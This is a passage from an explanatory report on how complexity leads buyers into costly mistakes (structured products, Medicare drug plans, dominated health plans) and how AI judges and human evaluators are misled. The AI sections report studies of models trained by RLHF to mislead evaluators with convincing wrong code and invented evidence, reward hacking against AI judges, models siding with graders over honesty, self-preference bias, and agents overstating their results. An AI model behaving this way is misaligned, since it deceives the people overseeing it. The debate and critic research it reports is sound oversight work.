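| Cheng and colleagues | A prosecutor | Convict or acquit | No |

A direct test wouldn't be difficult to run. Researchers could give people a knapsack problem with a dozen items, one of uncertain value, and compare their choices with no message, with full honesty and with the scheme that works best against a greedy receiver. To rule out mistakes in updating beliefs, the screen could show the item's new expected value after each message. An exact receiver's average payoff then couldn't be lower with either kind of message than with none, but a greedy receiver's could, as in the A, B, C example. If people's average payoffs also fell, the cause would have to be how they choose.

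The same test would reveal little about an AI agent that can run code. Twelve items have only 4,096 subsets, so a short program could check them all. An agent is more likely to struggle when it can't read off the values, as in Bansal and colleagues' market, where it had to contact each business to learn what an order would cost. A test for agents could combine that kind of search with a purchase whose parts come from different sellers, such as a trip or a building project, and let one of the sellers decide what to reveal first.

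## Market data: many options and complex products

Laboratory experiments on complexity use small stakes and invented products. Banks and insurers, by contrast, compete for people's actual savings and can study what sells. Their records show what people bought, but not what they wanted or how they decided, so a buyer who makes a mistake can look just like one with unusual tastes.

### Investments with an attractive best case

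A retail structured product is an investment for households that pays out according to a formula, usually one that depends on share prices. In 2007, the French bank Crédit Agricole sold one called Jayanne 4, which raised more than €2 billion. After eight years, buyers got their money back plus the larger of two amounts. One was 5% for each of the first three years, plus 5% for each later year in which none of four share indices was below its starting level. The other was the average gain of the four indices, based on readings every six months and capped at 100%. Buyers were guaranteed 15% and could hope for 40% or more. They got 16%, which is less than 2% a year.

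Célérier and Vallée (2016), in *Catering to investors through product complexity*, studied 53,541 of these products, worth about €1.45 trillion, that banks sold in 16 European countries between 2002 and 2010. To measure complexity, they wrote a program that counted three things in a standard English description of each formula: features, such as a limit on gains; scenarios, identified by words like "if" and "otherwise"; and characters. The average product had 2.5 features, and complexity rose by more than 15% over the period.

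They also recorded the headline rate, which is the annual return in the best case. Banks tend to advertise this rate and sometimes put it in the product's name. The headline rate averaged 8.2% among the 26,352 products with a fixed best-case payment, while the benchmark five-year interest rate was about 3.7%.

For 141 products linked to the same share index, Célérier and Vallée estimated the bank's markup, which is the price minus what the bank would have to spend in financial markets to cover the payout. For another 5,282 products, they knew what buyers eventually earned. The table shows how markups and buyers' earnings change with added complexity among otherwise similar products, in percentage points per year.

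| Added complexity | Headline rate | Bank's markup | Buyer's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| One more feature | +0.29 | +0.34 | −0.40 |
| One more scenario | +0.11 | +0.20 | −0.63 |
| 100 more characters | +0.02 (not significant) | +0.13 | −0.26 |

(The working paper's text gives 0.58 instead of 0.40 for the return buyers lose with each feature.) The average markup was 0.76% a year, so one more feature raised it by nearly half. The fees banks disclosed didn't rise with complexity, so the extra profit came from the part of the price buyers couldn't see. The markups come from a small sample, but unlike the returns, they don't depend on how markets moved after the sale.

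Few households could work out what one of these products is worth. They mostly lack the expertise, since Célérier and Vallée could price the products they studied with commercial software that banks also use. In Arora and colleagues' theory, by contrast, even buyers with computers could not detect that a loan portfolio had been rigged.

Banks designed these products to look attractive. A bank that can afford to pay 4% for certain can instead offer 8% if shares rise and nothing if they fall. If the two cases are equally likely, the average payout is the same, but a buyer who compares headline rates will prefer the second product. That product is also more complex, because its formula needs an extra condition. When the benchmark interest rate was one percentage point lower, the gap between it and the headline rate was 0.64 points wider, as one would expect if banks were trying to keep headline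 rates high.

The working paper concludes that banks seem to use complexity strategically. The published version, *Catering to Investors Through Security Design* (2017), describes complexity as a by-product of appealing to investors who want high returns. On that account, banks use complicated formulas to exploit investors' shortcut of comparing products by their best case.

Some buyers may have wanted exactly these risks and had no other way to get them. Célérier and Vallée doubt that this explains the whole pattern. Savings banks, whose customers mostly have low or middle incomes, sold the most complex products, and many features have no clear effect on risk. But according to Faculti's *Can Security Design Foster Household Risk-Taking?* (2024), Célérier has since shown that similar payoffs can encourage households to take more investment risk. That could benefit somebody who would otherwise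 keep all her savings in a bank account, even after paying the markup.

### Choosing a drug plan

Medicare is the US public health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over. Since 2006, its members have been able to buy prescription drug cover, called Part D, from private insurers. In the first year, a typical member could choose from more than 40 stand-alone plans. Members knew each plan's premium in advance, but their out-of-pocket costs depended on which drugs they would need.

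Abaluck and Gruber (2011), in *Choice Inconsistencies among the Elderly*, used pharmacy records for 477,393 people to estimate what each would have paid under every drug plan in their area. Only 12.2% had chosen the cheapest, and on average people could have saved 30.9% of what they spent. Over 70% could have found a cheaper plan that was no riskier, with a typical saving of 23.3%, so a desire for protection against an unusually expensive year explains at most part of the overspending.

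One reason is that people gave premiums more than five times as much weight as out-of-pocket costs. By these estimates, if an insurer cut a plan's premium by $100 and raised its expected out-of-pocket costs by $100, the odds that somebody chose it over any given rival would rise by about half, even though its expected total cost would stay the same. The true imbalance may be smaller, because Abaluck and Gruber had to use what people actually spent instead of what they expected to spend. They tested for this problem and found it didn't change their main conclusion.

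People also seemed to choose features without considering their own needs. The standard plan paid nothing towards annual drug costs between $2,250 and $5,100, a gap known as the donut hole. About 10% of people bought a plan that covered the gap, and this share was nearly the same for light and heavy users of prescription drugs. Personal taste probably doesn't explain this, since the cover was worth far more to heavy users than to light ones.

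Comparing 40 plans is tedious by hand but easy for a computer, and Medicare's website had a calculator that did it. Abaluck and Gruber describe a field experiment by Kling and colleagues (2008), who told people what each plan would cost them given their past prescriptions. These people were more likely to switch plans and ended up with lower costs. This suggests that at least some of them had been paying more unintentionally.

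Evidence that insurers deliberately exploited the focus on premiums is weaker. Abaluck and Gruber mention that some insurers may have charged low premiums in 2006 to attract customers, planning to raise them later. When they redo the calculation with 2007 premiums, the average possible saving falls from 30.9% to 25%. But they didn't test what insurers intended.

### Do people learn?

Part D was new in 2006, so people may have made mistakes that they later corrected. *Sinking, Swimming, or Learning to Swim in Medicare Part D* (Ketcham, Lucarelli and colleagues, 2012) followed members into the second year. Overspending fell by $298 on average, and 81% of people improved. Those who had overspent most in 2006 improved most, as did those who switched plans. Some of the improvement could be chance, because people with an unusually bad result one year tend to do better the next even if they have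 learned nothing.

Later evidence is less encouraging. In *Self-Reported Plan Switching in Medicare Part D* (2014), which covers 2006 to 2010, fewer than a quarter of members said they had switched plans, and elderly members who had switched didn't save significantly more than those who hadn't. Ketcham (2014), in *Modeling and Evaluating Consumers' Prescription Drug Plans Choices in Medicare Part D*, reports that during the programme's first five years the average member could have saved $292 to $520 by buying the same drugs under another plan. He calls this overspending persistent and asks whether people were confused or chose to pay for better service and protection against risk.

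*Choice inconsistencies among the elderly* (2016), a comment that shares its title with the paper it criticises, supports the second explanation. It finds that 79% of choices between 2006 and 2010 satisfied basic axioms of consumer theory, and that a model without psychological biases predicted new choices better than one with them. These results are compatible with the earlier finding that most people could have found a cheaper plan with no more risk, if people also cared about something else, such as customer service. But satisfying the axioms shows only that some sensible set of preferences could explain a choice. In a reply, Abaluck and Gruber argued that tests like this are bound to miss many mistakes, and that their own model fits the data better.

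The two sides agree that most people didn't choose the cheapest plan, but disagree about how much of the extra cost was a mistake. That can't be determined from purchase data without assumptions about what people want.

### What purchases can't reveal

Echenique, Golovin and Wierman made a related point about computational hardness in *A Revealed Preference Approach to Computational Complexity in Economics* (2011). Standard theory assumes that a consumer buys the basket she likes best among those she can afford, but finding that basket can be NP-hard. One might hope to learn from her purchases whether she solves such problems.

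A simplified version of their argument shows why this can't work. Suppose an economist has records of 50 shopping trips and can rank the 50 baskets so that, on every trip, the shopper bought the highest-ranked one she could afford. The shopper may have solved a hard problem each time. Or she may care only about those 50 baskets, and value any larger basket no more than the best of the 50 it contains. She could then shop perfectly, and leave the same records, by going down a list of the 50 and stopping at the first basket within her budget.

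Echenique and colleagues prove that this is true in general. Any set of purchases that could come from maximising some utility function could also come from maximising one that is easy to maximise. Consistent purchases therefore can't show that people solve intractable problems, and neither can the 79% of drug-plan choices that satisfied the axioms.

Purchases can also hide a mistake. Suppose the greedy shopper buys A after a "good" report. She expects 60 from A, but could have had 100 by buying B and C. An economist who sees this choice but doesn't know the values can't detect the mistake, and he might conclude that A is worth more to her than B and C together.

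### Plans that are worse in every case

Researchers can avoid this problem when one option is dominated, meaning that another leaves the buyer better off whatever happens. Suppose two health plans differ only in their premium and their deductible, the amount a patient pays before the insurer starts to pay. One plan has a $250 lower deductible but a $500 higher premium. Anyone who chooses it loses at least $250, however much care she needs.

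In *Choose to Lose* (2017), Bhargava, Loewenstein and Sydnor studied 23,894 employees at a large US firm who could choose among 48 health plans that differed only in how they split costs between the employee and the insurer. Most employees chose a dominated plan, which no ordinary attitude to risk or belief about one's future health can justify. The extra spending came to 24% of the premiums for the plans they chose. Employees with low incomes were more likely to choose a dominated plan, and most people didn't move to a better plan the following year.

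To find out why people made these costly mistakes, the researchers ran experiments with hypothetical plans. The main cause was that people didn't understand how health insurance works. It was not the length or complexity of the menu, or an informed wish to avoid high deductibles, which would have been the most plausible hidden preference. The study provides the clearest evidence of costly mistakes in a real market, and its results count against the number of options as their main cause.

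Dominated plans also appear where employees have few options to compare. In *Dominated Options in Health Insurance Plans*, Liu and Sydnor estimate that the high-deductible plan dominates the lower-deductible one at roughly half of the firms that offer both. *Links Between Puzzles in Household Finance* (2024) examines whether employees at a large public university who choose a dominated health plan also tend to fail to claim their employer's matching retirement contributions, a mistake people can make even without a long list of options.

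Having more options can still make it harder to choose well. In *Physician Trainees' Decision Making and Information Processing*, medical students and residents, who were highly numerate, picked the cheapest drug plan only 48% of the time. Their odds of finding it were about ten times higher with three plans than with nine. But nine plans are far too few to make the problem computationally hard. These participants were also looking for the cheapest plan, whereas many of the firm's employees may not have known how to tell which plan was cheaper.

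An employer can end up offering a dominated plan without wanting anyone to make a mistake. If sicker employees prefer low deductibles, and the employer bases each plan's premium on the medical costs of the people who choose it, the low-deductible plan can become so expensive that it is dominated. The banks that designed structured products had a much clearer motive to want mistakes, but it is harder to rule out that their customers bought the products because of hidden preferences.

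The remedy most likely to work depends on why people make mistakes. *Why do few Medicare beneficiaries switch their Part D prescription drug plans?* suggests offering fewer options, setting defaults and providing trusted advisers. If people don't understand insurance, a shorter list may still contain a dominated plan that they find attractive. Telling each person what every plan would cost her, as Kling and colleagues did, addresses that problem directly.

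## Judging AI outputs: the same weakness and the tests of it

A computer can calculate what each drug plan would cost, but someone who asks an AI model for a long program, a proof or a research plan often has no such figure to judge the output by. She has to accept or reject it, and checking it properly may take more time or skill than she has.

AI developers have the same problem on a larger scale, because they train their models on judges' verdicts. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the ratings. An algorithm then adjusts the first model to produce highly rated answers more often. The judge can also be another AI model. According to *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), such judges now help train reward models, moderate content and check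 quality in industry.

### The AI model as sender

In persuasion theory terms, the AI model is the sender and the judge is the receiver. The state of the world is whether the output is correct, or which of several outputs is best. The message is the output and any explanation the model adds. The judge accepts the output, rejects it or ranks it against others.

The judge sees the whole output but may not be able to work out how good it is, just as the buyer of loan bundles could read every contract but couldn't work out what the bundles were worth. A program with 30 yes-or-no settings has about a billion possible inputs and is correct only if it handles all of them correctly. A plan can contain no mistakes and still be much worse than one nobody has suggested.

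A judge who can't check everything relies on cues. A fluent, detailed and confident answer may be more likely to be right than a muddled one, and a program that passes a few tests is more likely to be right than one that fails them. These shortcuts are reasonable, but training an AI on the judge's verdicts can make the cues much less reliable.

Suppose a model attempts 100 programming problems and can solve only 40 of them. The judge runs three tests on each program and approves those that pass. At first, a tenth of the 60 wrong programs pass, so she approves 40 + 6 = 46 programs, of which 87% are correct. Training then makes the model more likely to write the kinds of program she approved. On the 60 problems it can't solve, she approves only wrong programs that pass her tests, so the model learns to write more of those. If half of its wrong programs pass after training, she approves 40 +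 30 = 70, of which only 57% are correct. Her approval rate has risen by 24 percentage points, but the model solves no more problems than before.

This can happen without anybody intending it, and without the model knowing that a judge exists, because the algorithm makes approved outputs more common. On problems the model can solve, the same process can improve it, because correct programs also pass the tests. The danger is greatest when the model can easily find a convincing answer but not a correct one.

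### Where the comparison breaks down

Unlike the prosecutor, an AI model doesn't announce a scheme. Its developer doesn't know how often it argues convincingly for wrong answers, and can't find out without knowing the right ones. In the programming example, the judge should be 87% confident in an approved program before training and 57% confident afterwards, but she can't tell from what she sees that the figure has changed. She may therefore have the wrong beliefs as well as a poor way of choosing, and experiments on judging usually can't separate the two. AI models can also state falsehoods, which the theory of persuasion rules out.

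Models and judges also interact many times. Over a long training run, a model can learn a judge's habits by trial and error, much as a sender could find the greedy shopper's threshold. But repetition also helps developers, who can ask experts to recheck a sample of old verdicts and can replace a judge who turns out to be unreliable.

Tools can make an even bigger difference. A judge can run a program, look up a quotation or ask a second model to search for mistakes. If the output is a formal proof, proof-checking software can settle whether it is valid. Other tools are only partial checks, since a program can pass a fixed test and still fail in use, as the diesel engines did.

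### People judging a model trained for approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. In the first of two tasks, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,800 words, so somebody reading 250 words a minute could read about a fifth of one in that time. In the second task, the model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct, during which they could write and run their own tests.

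The researchers hired 35 experienced readers for the questions and 10 students with Python experience for the programs. For each task they sampled 250 questions and collected verdicts on the outputs the model gave before and after RLHF. The evaluators didn't know which version they were judging, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

The training signals imitated real feedback. For the questions, one reward model predicted people's ratings of arguments about such passages. Another predicted users' preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing answers from two models. For the programs, evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests each time, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem.

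| Training signal | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of arguments about passages | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Chatbot Arena preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Two simplest tests (programs) | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. After RLHF with the first training signal, evaluators were wrong more often than if they had tossed a coin, so, like the greedy shopper, they would have been better off without the message.

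Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't being lazy. But the trained model's wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, while the original model's typically failed the first. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator tried, but only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests, compared with 58.3% for the original's. The trained model also wrote less readable code, which led evaluators to rely more on tests. When answering questions, it invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less.

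When Wen and colleagues instead trained models on true correctness, the models' mistakes misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed training signal caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself. But the models were small even for 2024, with about 7 billion parameters, and the researchers deliberately made the training signal for programming as weak as the evaluators' own checks. Judging was also hard largely because the evaluators had limited time. The benchmark's correct answers came from people with no time limit, so the experiment shows the effect of too little time rather than of a computationally hard problem.

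### What sways AI judges

An AI judge can read a whole passage in seconds, but it may still be biased, like the shopping agents that favoured products in the top row. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested 15 AI judges for such biases. Seven were ordinary language models. The other eight were typed decision models, which give a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text and cost far less to run.

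Each judge compared pairs of answers. In each pair, the test data marked one answer as better. The judge then compared the same pairs again with one change, such as a different order or a fake citation. Judges sometimes change their verdicts even when given the same prompt twice, so the researchers subtracted these random changes from their counts.

The order of the two answers now has little effect on the verdicts of the leading language models. Swapping the answers changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 beyond chance for the five models from 2026, compared with 37 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, which are older. All eight decision models were still sensitive to order, despite instructions to ignore it. A developer can remove this bias by asking in both orders and averaging the two probabilities, which doubles the number of queries.

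Length still matters, but its effect has reversed since GPT-3.5 Turbo, which favoured padded answers. The five 2026 language models penalised padding, so they often switched away from the better answer when it was padded. Judges of images and text may differ. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that length biased them more than order did, and that some strongly favoured longer answers.

Emotional tone had the largest effect on the decision models. When the better answer took on a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, a typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. Tone also swayed the 2026 language models. Invented citations made the judges less likely to choose the answer that contained them. A typical decision model was right 66% of the time without a citation, 81% with one on the worse answer and 41% with one on the better answer. The model was avoiding the citation in both cases, so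 the rise to 81% doesn't mean it was judging more carefully.

These two results may have other explanations. GPT-4-Turbo wrote the emotional versions and may have made them less clear, and the better answer was better partly because it was clear. It can also be sensible to distrust an invented citation, particularly if it is implausible. None of these comparisons was especially hard, either. With no misleading cue, the 2026 language models chose the better answer 94% to 98% of the time on maths and science questions, and 72% to 80% of the time on a broader set of requests.

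A second AI judge may catch fewer of these errors than expected, because Lukassen and colleagues found that the decision models and the 2026 language models tended to change their verdicts on the same prompts. A decision model's stated confidence is a better warning sign. In most of the tests, the decision models changed 30% of the verdicts made with less than 60% confidence, but only 3% of those made with more than 90%. But emotional tone, and citations on the better answer, could overturn even confident verdicts.

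### Models that prefer their own work

A judge choosing the best of several outputs will choose badly if it favours its own. Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025) cites an experiment in which language models screened job applicants' résumés. The models consistently preferred résumés they had written to those written by people or other models, even when the researchers controlled for quality. The measured bias against human-written résumés ranged from 68% to 88%. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that greater capability didn't reduce the bias and sometimes made it worse.

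When a model prefers its own answer, that answer may in fact be the better one. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) points out that simple comparisons can mix bias with real differences in quality, and that some researchers use tasks with checkable answers to separate the two.

The research group Epoch AI has graded by hand AI models' work on tasks that its own staff regularly do. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes these tasks, which include graphic design and planning research projects. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports on a November follow-up that tested six recent models. It reports that none met the group's standard for employees on any task, and that the models preferred their own output to better human work. They would therefore have been poor judges of whether to use their own work or a person's.

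In the same tests, Claude Fable 5.2 had a hand-graded average of 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra had 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. Someone who relied on benchmark scores, a familiar cue, to choose between them would have had no reason to expect the gap.

Models can also oversell their results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which AI agents tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, despite experiments that used thousands of dollars of computing time. The agents' write-ups overstated their results, so a judge who read only the write-ups would have overrated the work.

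### Training against an AI judge

A judge's mistakes matter more when a model is trained on its verdicts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read each solution and gave eight verdicts on whether its final answer was correct. The reward was the share of verdicts in the solution's favour. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

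In the basic version, the model's reward kept rising while the judge got worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The model's accuracy peaked at about 73% and then fell. A developer without an answer key would have seen only the rising reward and wouldn't have known when to stop training.

This pattern, like the one that Wen and colleagues found, can arise even if the model has no beliefs about what its judge wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) looks for models that do act on such beliefs. This is hard to detect from behaviour, because a model that aims to please its grader behaves the same as one that aims to do what its developers want whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

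The researchers therefore gave copies of the same model opposite beliefs. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. For the other copy, they reversed the two preferences. They used training rather than a statement in the prompt because a model might disbelieve the statement or recognise it as a test. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest.

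They did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the two beliefs grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Tests with trivial preferences, such as whether code should use double quotes, showed a change in the same direction. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model increasingly sided with the grader over users or developers during training, although the strength of the trend varied between tasks. When the documents instead described conflicts between users and developers or other parties, the model's preference between them changed comparatively little.

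Training a model to cheat on tests had a similar effect. Opposite beliefs about the grader changed behaviour by an average of 33 percentage points in the open model gpt-oss-120b, and by 86 in a version that had learned to cheat.

These o3 versions weren't finished products, and safety training might have changed the result. The documents also had an effect unrelated to the grader. Both sets made the early version break fewer promises, probably because they drew attention to honesty. That effect doesn't explain the gap between the two copies, because both sets discussed honesty.

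A model that acts on its beliefs about the judge is closer to the sender in persuasion theory than one whose behavior only reflects training on past verdicts. It might adapt to a new judge as soon as it learned what that judge rewards, without further training. If so, replacing the judge would protect developers less than they might expect.

### Debate experiments with human judges

Debate gives the judge a second adviser that argues against the first. Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. In the usual version, the researchers assign that answer, and it is wrong half the time.

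Khan and colleagues (2024) gave the debaters a passage that the judge couldn't see, and debate helped the judge find the right answer. Kenton and colleagues (2024) included mathematics, coding and logic questions on which the judge saw the same material as the debaters. On those questions, debate helped little or not at all. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, suggest that some of the earlier gains came from finding evidence in the passage rather than from better checking. The questions on which everyone saw the same material are closer to the situation of a judge who has the whole output but can't tell whether it is right.

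According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), Khan and colleagues also found that judges relying on a single consultant became less accurate as the consultants improved, because the judges agreed more often with stronger consultants.

Later experiments with people have been more encouraging. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judged factual claims about it. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With consultancy, in which they heard from a single adviser, it went from 61.4% to 60.0%. Accuracy under consultancy fell most among people with mainstream views, from 63.4% to 55.9%.

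*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* covers 507 people and a range of AI judges. The questions were about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, each with three turns of up to 100 words. Judges answered each question before and after the debate. The researchers recruited roughly as many people whose general view of a topic was right as people whose view was wrong, which partly explains why people's accuracy was so low before the debate.

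| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma-3-4B were statistically significant. People who heard from a single consultant went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group started ten points lower, which left it more room to improve, but it finished about nine points higher.

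Most of the AI judges already knew a lot about the topics, so the debate could teach them little and might mislead them. To make them more like the human judges, the researchers told some of them to start with a correct or incorrect general view. Debate then helped GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but not Claude Sonnet 4. Among the Claude judges with the incorrect view, accuracy fell from 13% to 8%.

Using several human judges helped if they voted separately. When the researchers weighted votes by confidence, groups went from 45.8% correct before the debate to 65.3% afterwards. Letting people discuss the debate before giving a final answer did not improve accuracy further. AI judges did worse when they had to reach a consensus. The accuracy of three-member panels of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 49% to 44% during the discussion. In such panels, judges in the minority often gave way, and did so somewhat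 more often when they were right than when they were wrong. Panels of different models showed the opposite pattern.

### When a critic helps an AI judge

Elasky and colleagues studied AI judges on problems with checkable answers. A stronger model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. In the debate version, a critic said whether it agreed, and both then argued their case. In the consultancy version, only the proposer argued. In both versions, a weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. Unlike in most earlier work, neither the proposer nor the critic had to defend an answer it had assessed as wrong.

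The table shows how much higher the judge's score was with debate than with consultancy. The score runs from 0 to 100 and gives equal weight to identifying correct and incorrect solutions. The last column shows how often judges who reached the right verdict had worked through the solution themselves.

| Proposer and critic → judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked for itself (consultancy → debate) |
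|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B → Qwen3.5-35B | Programs | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro → Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6 → Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B → gpt-oss-20B | Programs | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B → Qwen3-4B | Programs | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

The first gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt, and the last two weren't statistically significant. In the three successful pairings, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones hardly any more often.

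In those pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarised what the critic had said. The greedy shopper's rival helps her for the same two reasons: he names a basket she had missed, and she adds up its value herself. Five pairings are too few to show which condition matters more, or to separate the effect of either from that of the models' general ability.

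The critic's opening statement provided nearly all of the benefit. In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the opening statements agreed 94% to 99% of the time with judges who saw the full debate. So these experiments support giving the judge an independent critic. They provide much less evidence about the theory of debate, in which the back-and-forth narrows a disagreement to a single step.

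### Training with a critic

Kenton and colleagues also tested whether a critic helps while a model is still learning, by adding one to their mathematics experiment. The same model wrote solutions as Alice and criticised them as Bob. Alice's reward was still the share of the judge's verdicts in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share.

With Bob present, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Alice's accuracy peaked at about 75%, compared with 73% without a critic and 77% when an answer key replaced the judge. More importantly, it then stayed near its peak, so a developer with no answer key would lose less accuracy by stopping training at the wrong time. With an even weaker judge, the model learned to exploit the judge faster, but letting Alice reply to Bob made up for this.

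The critic can exploit the judge's habits too. In early trials with no limit on length, Bob's critiques became much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured longer text. According to Kenton and colleagues, solutions became more accurate in a separate 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

Kenton and colleagues fixed the problem by penalising critiques that went over a word limit, and limits of up to 150 words worked. A critique this short can point out a wrong step in a calculation, but it may leave too little room to explain a subtler mistake.
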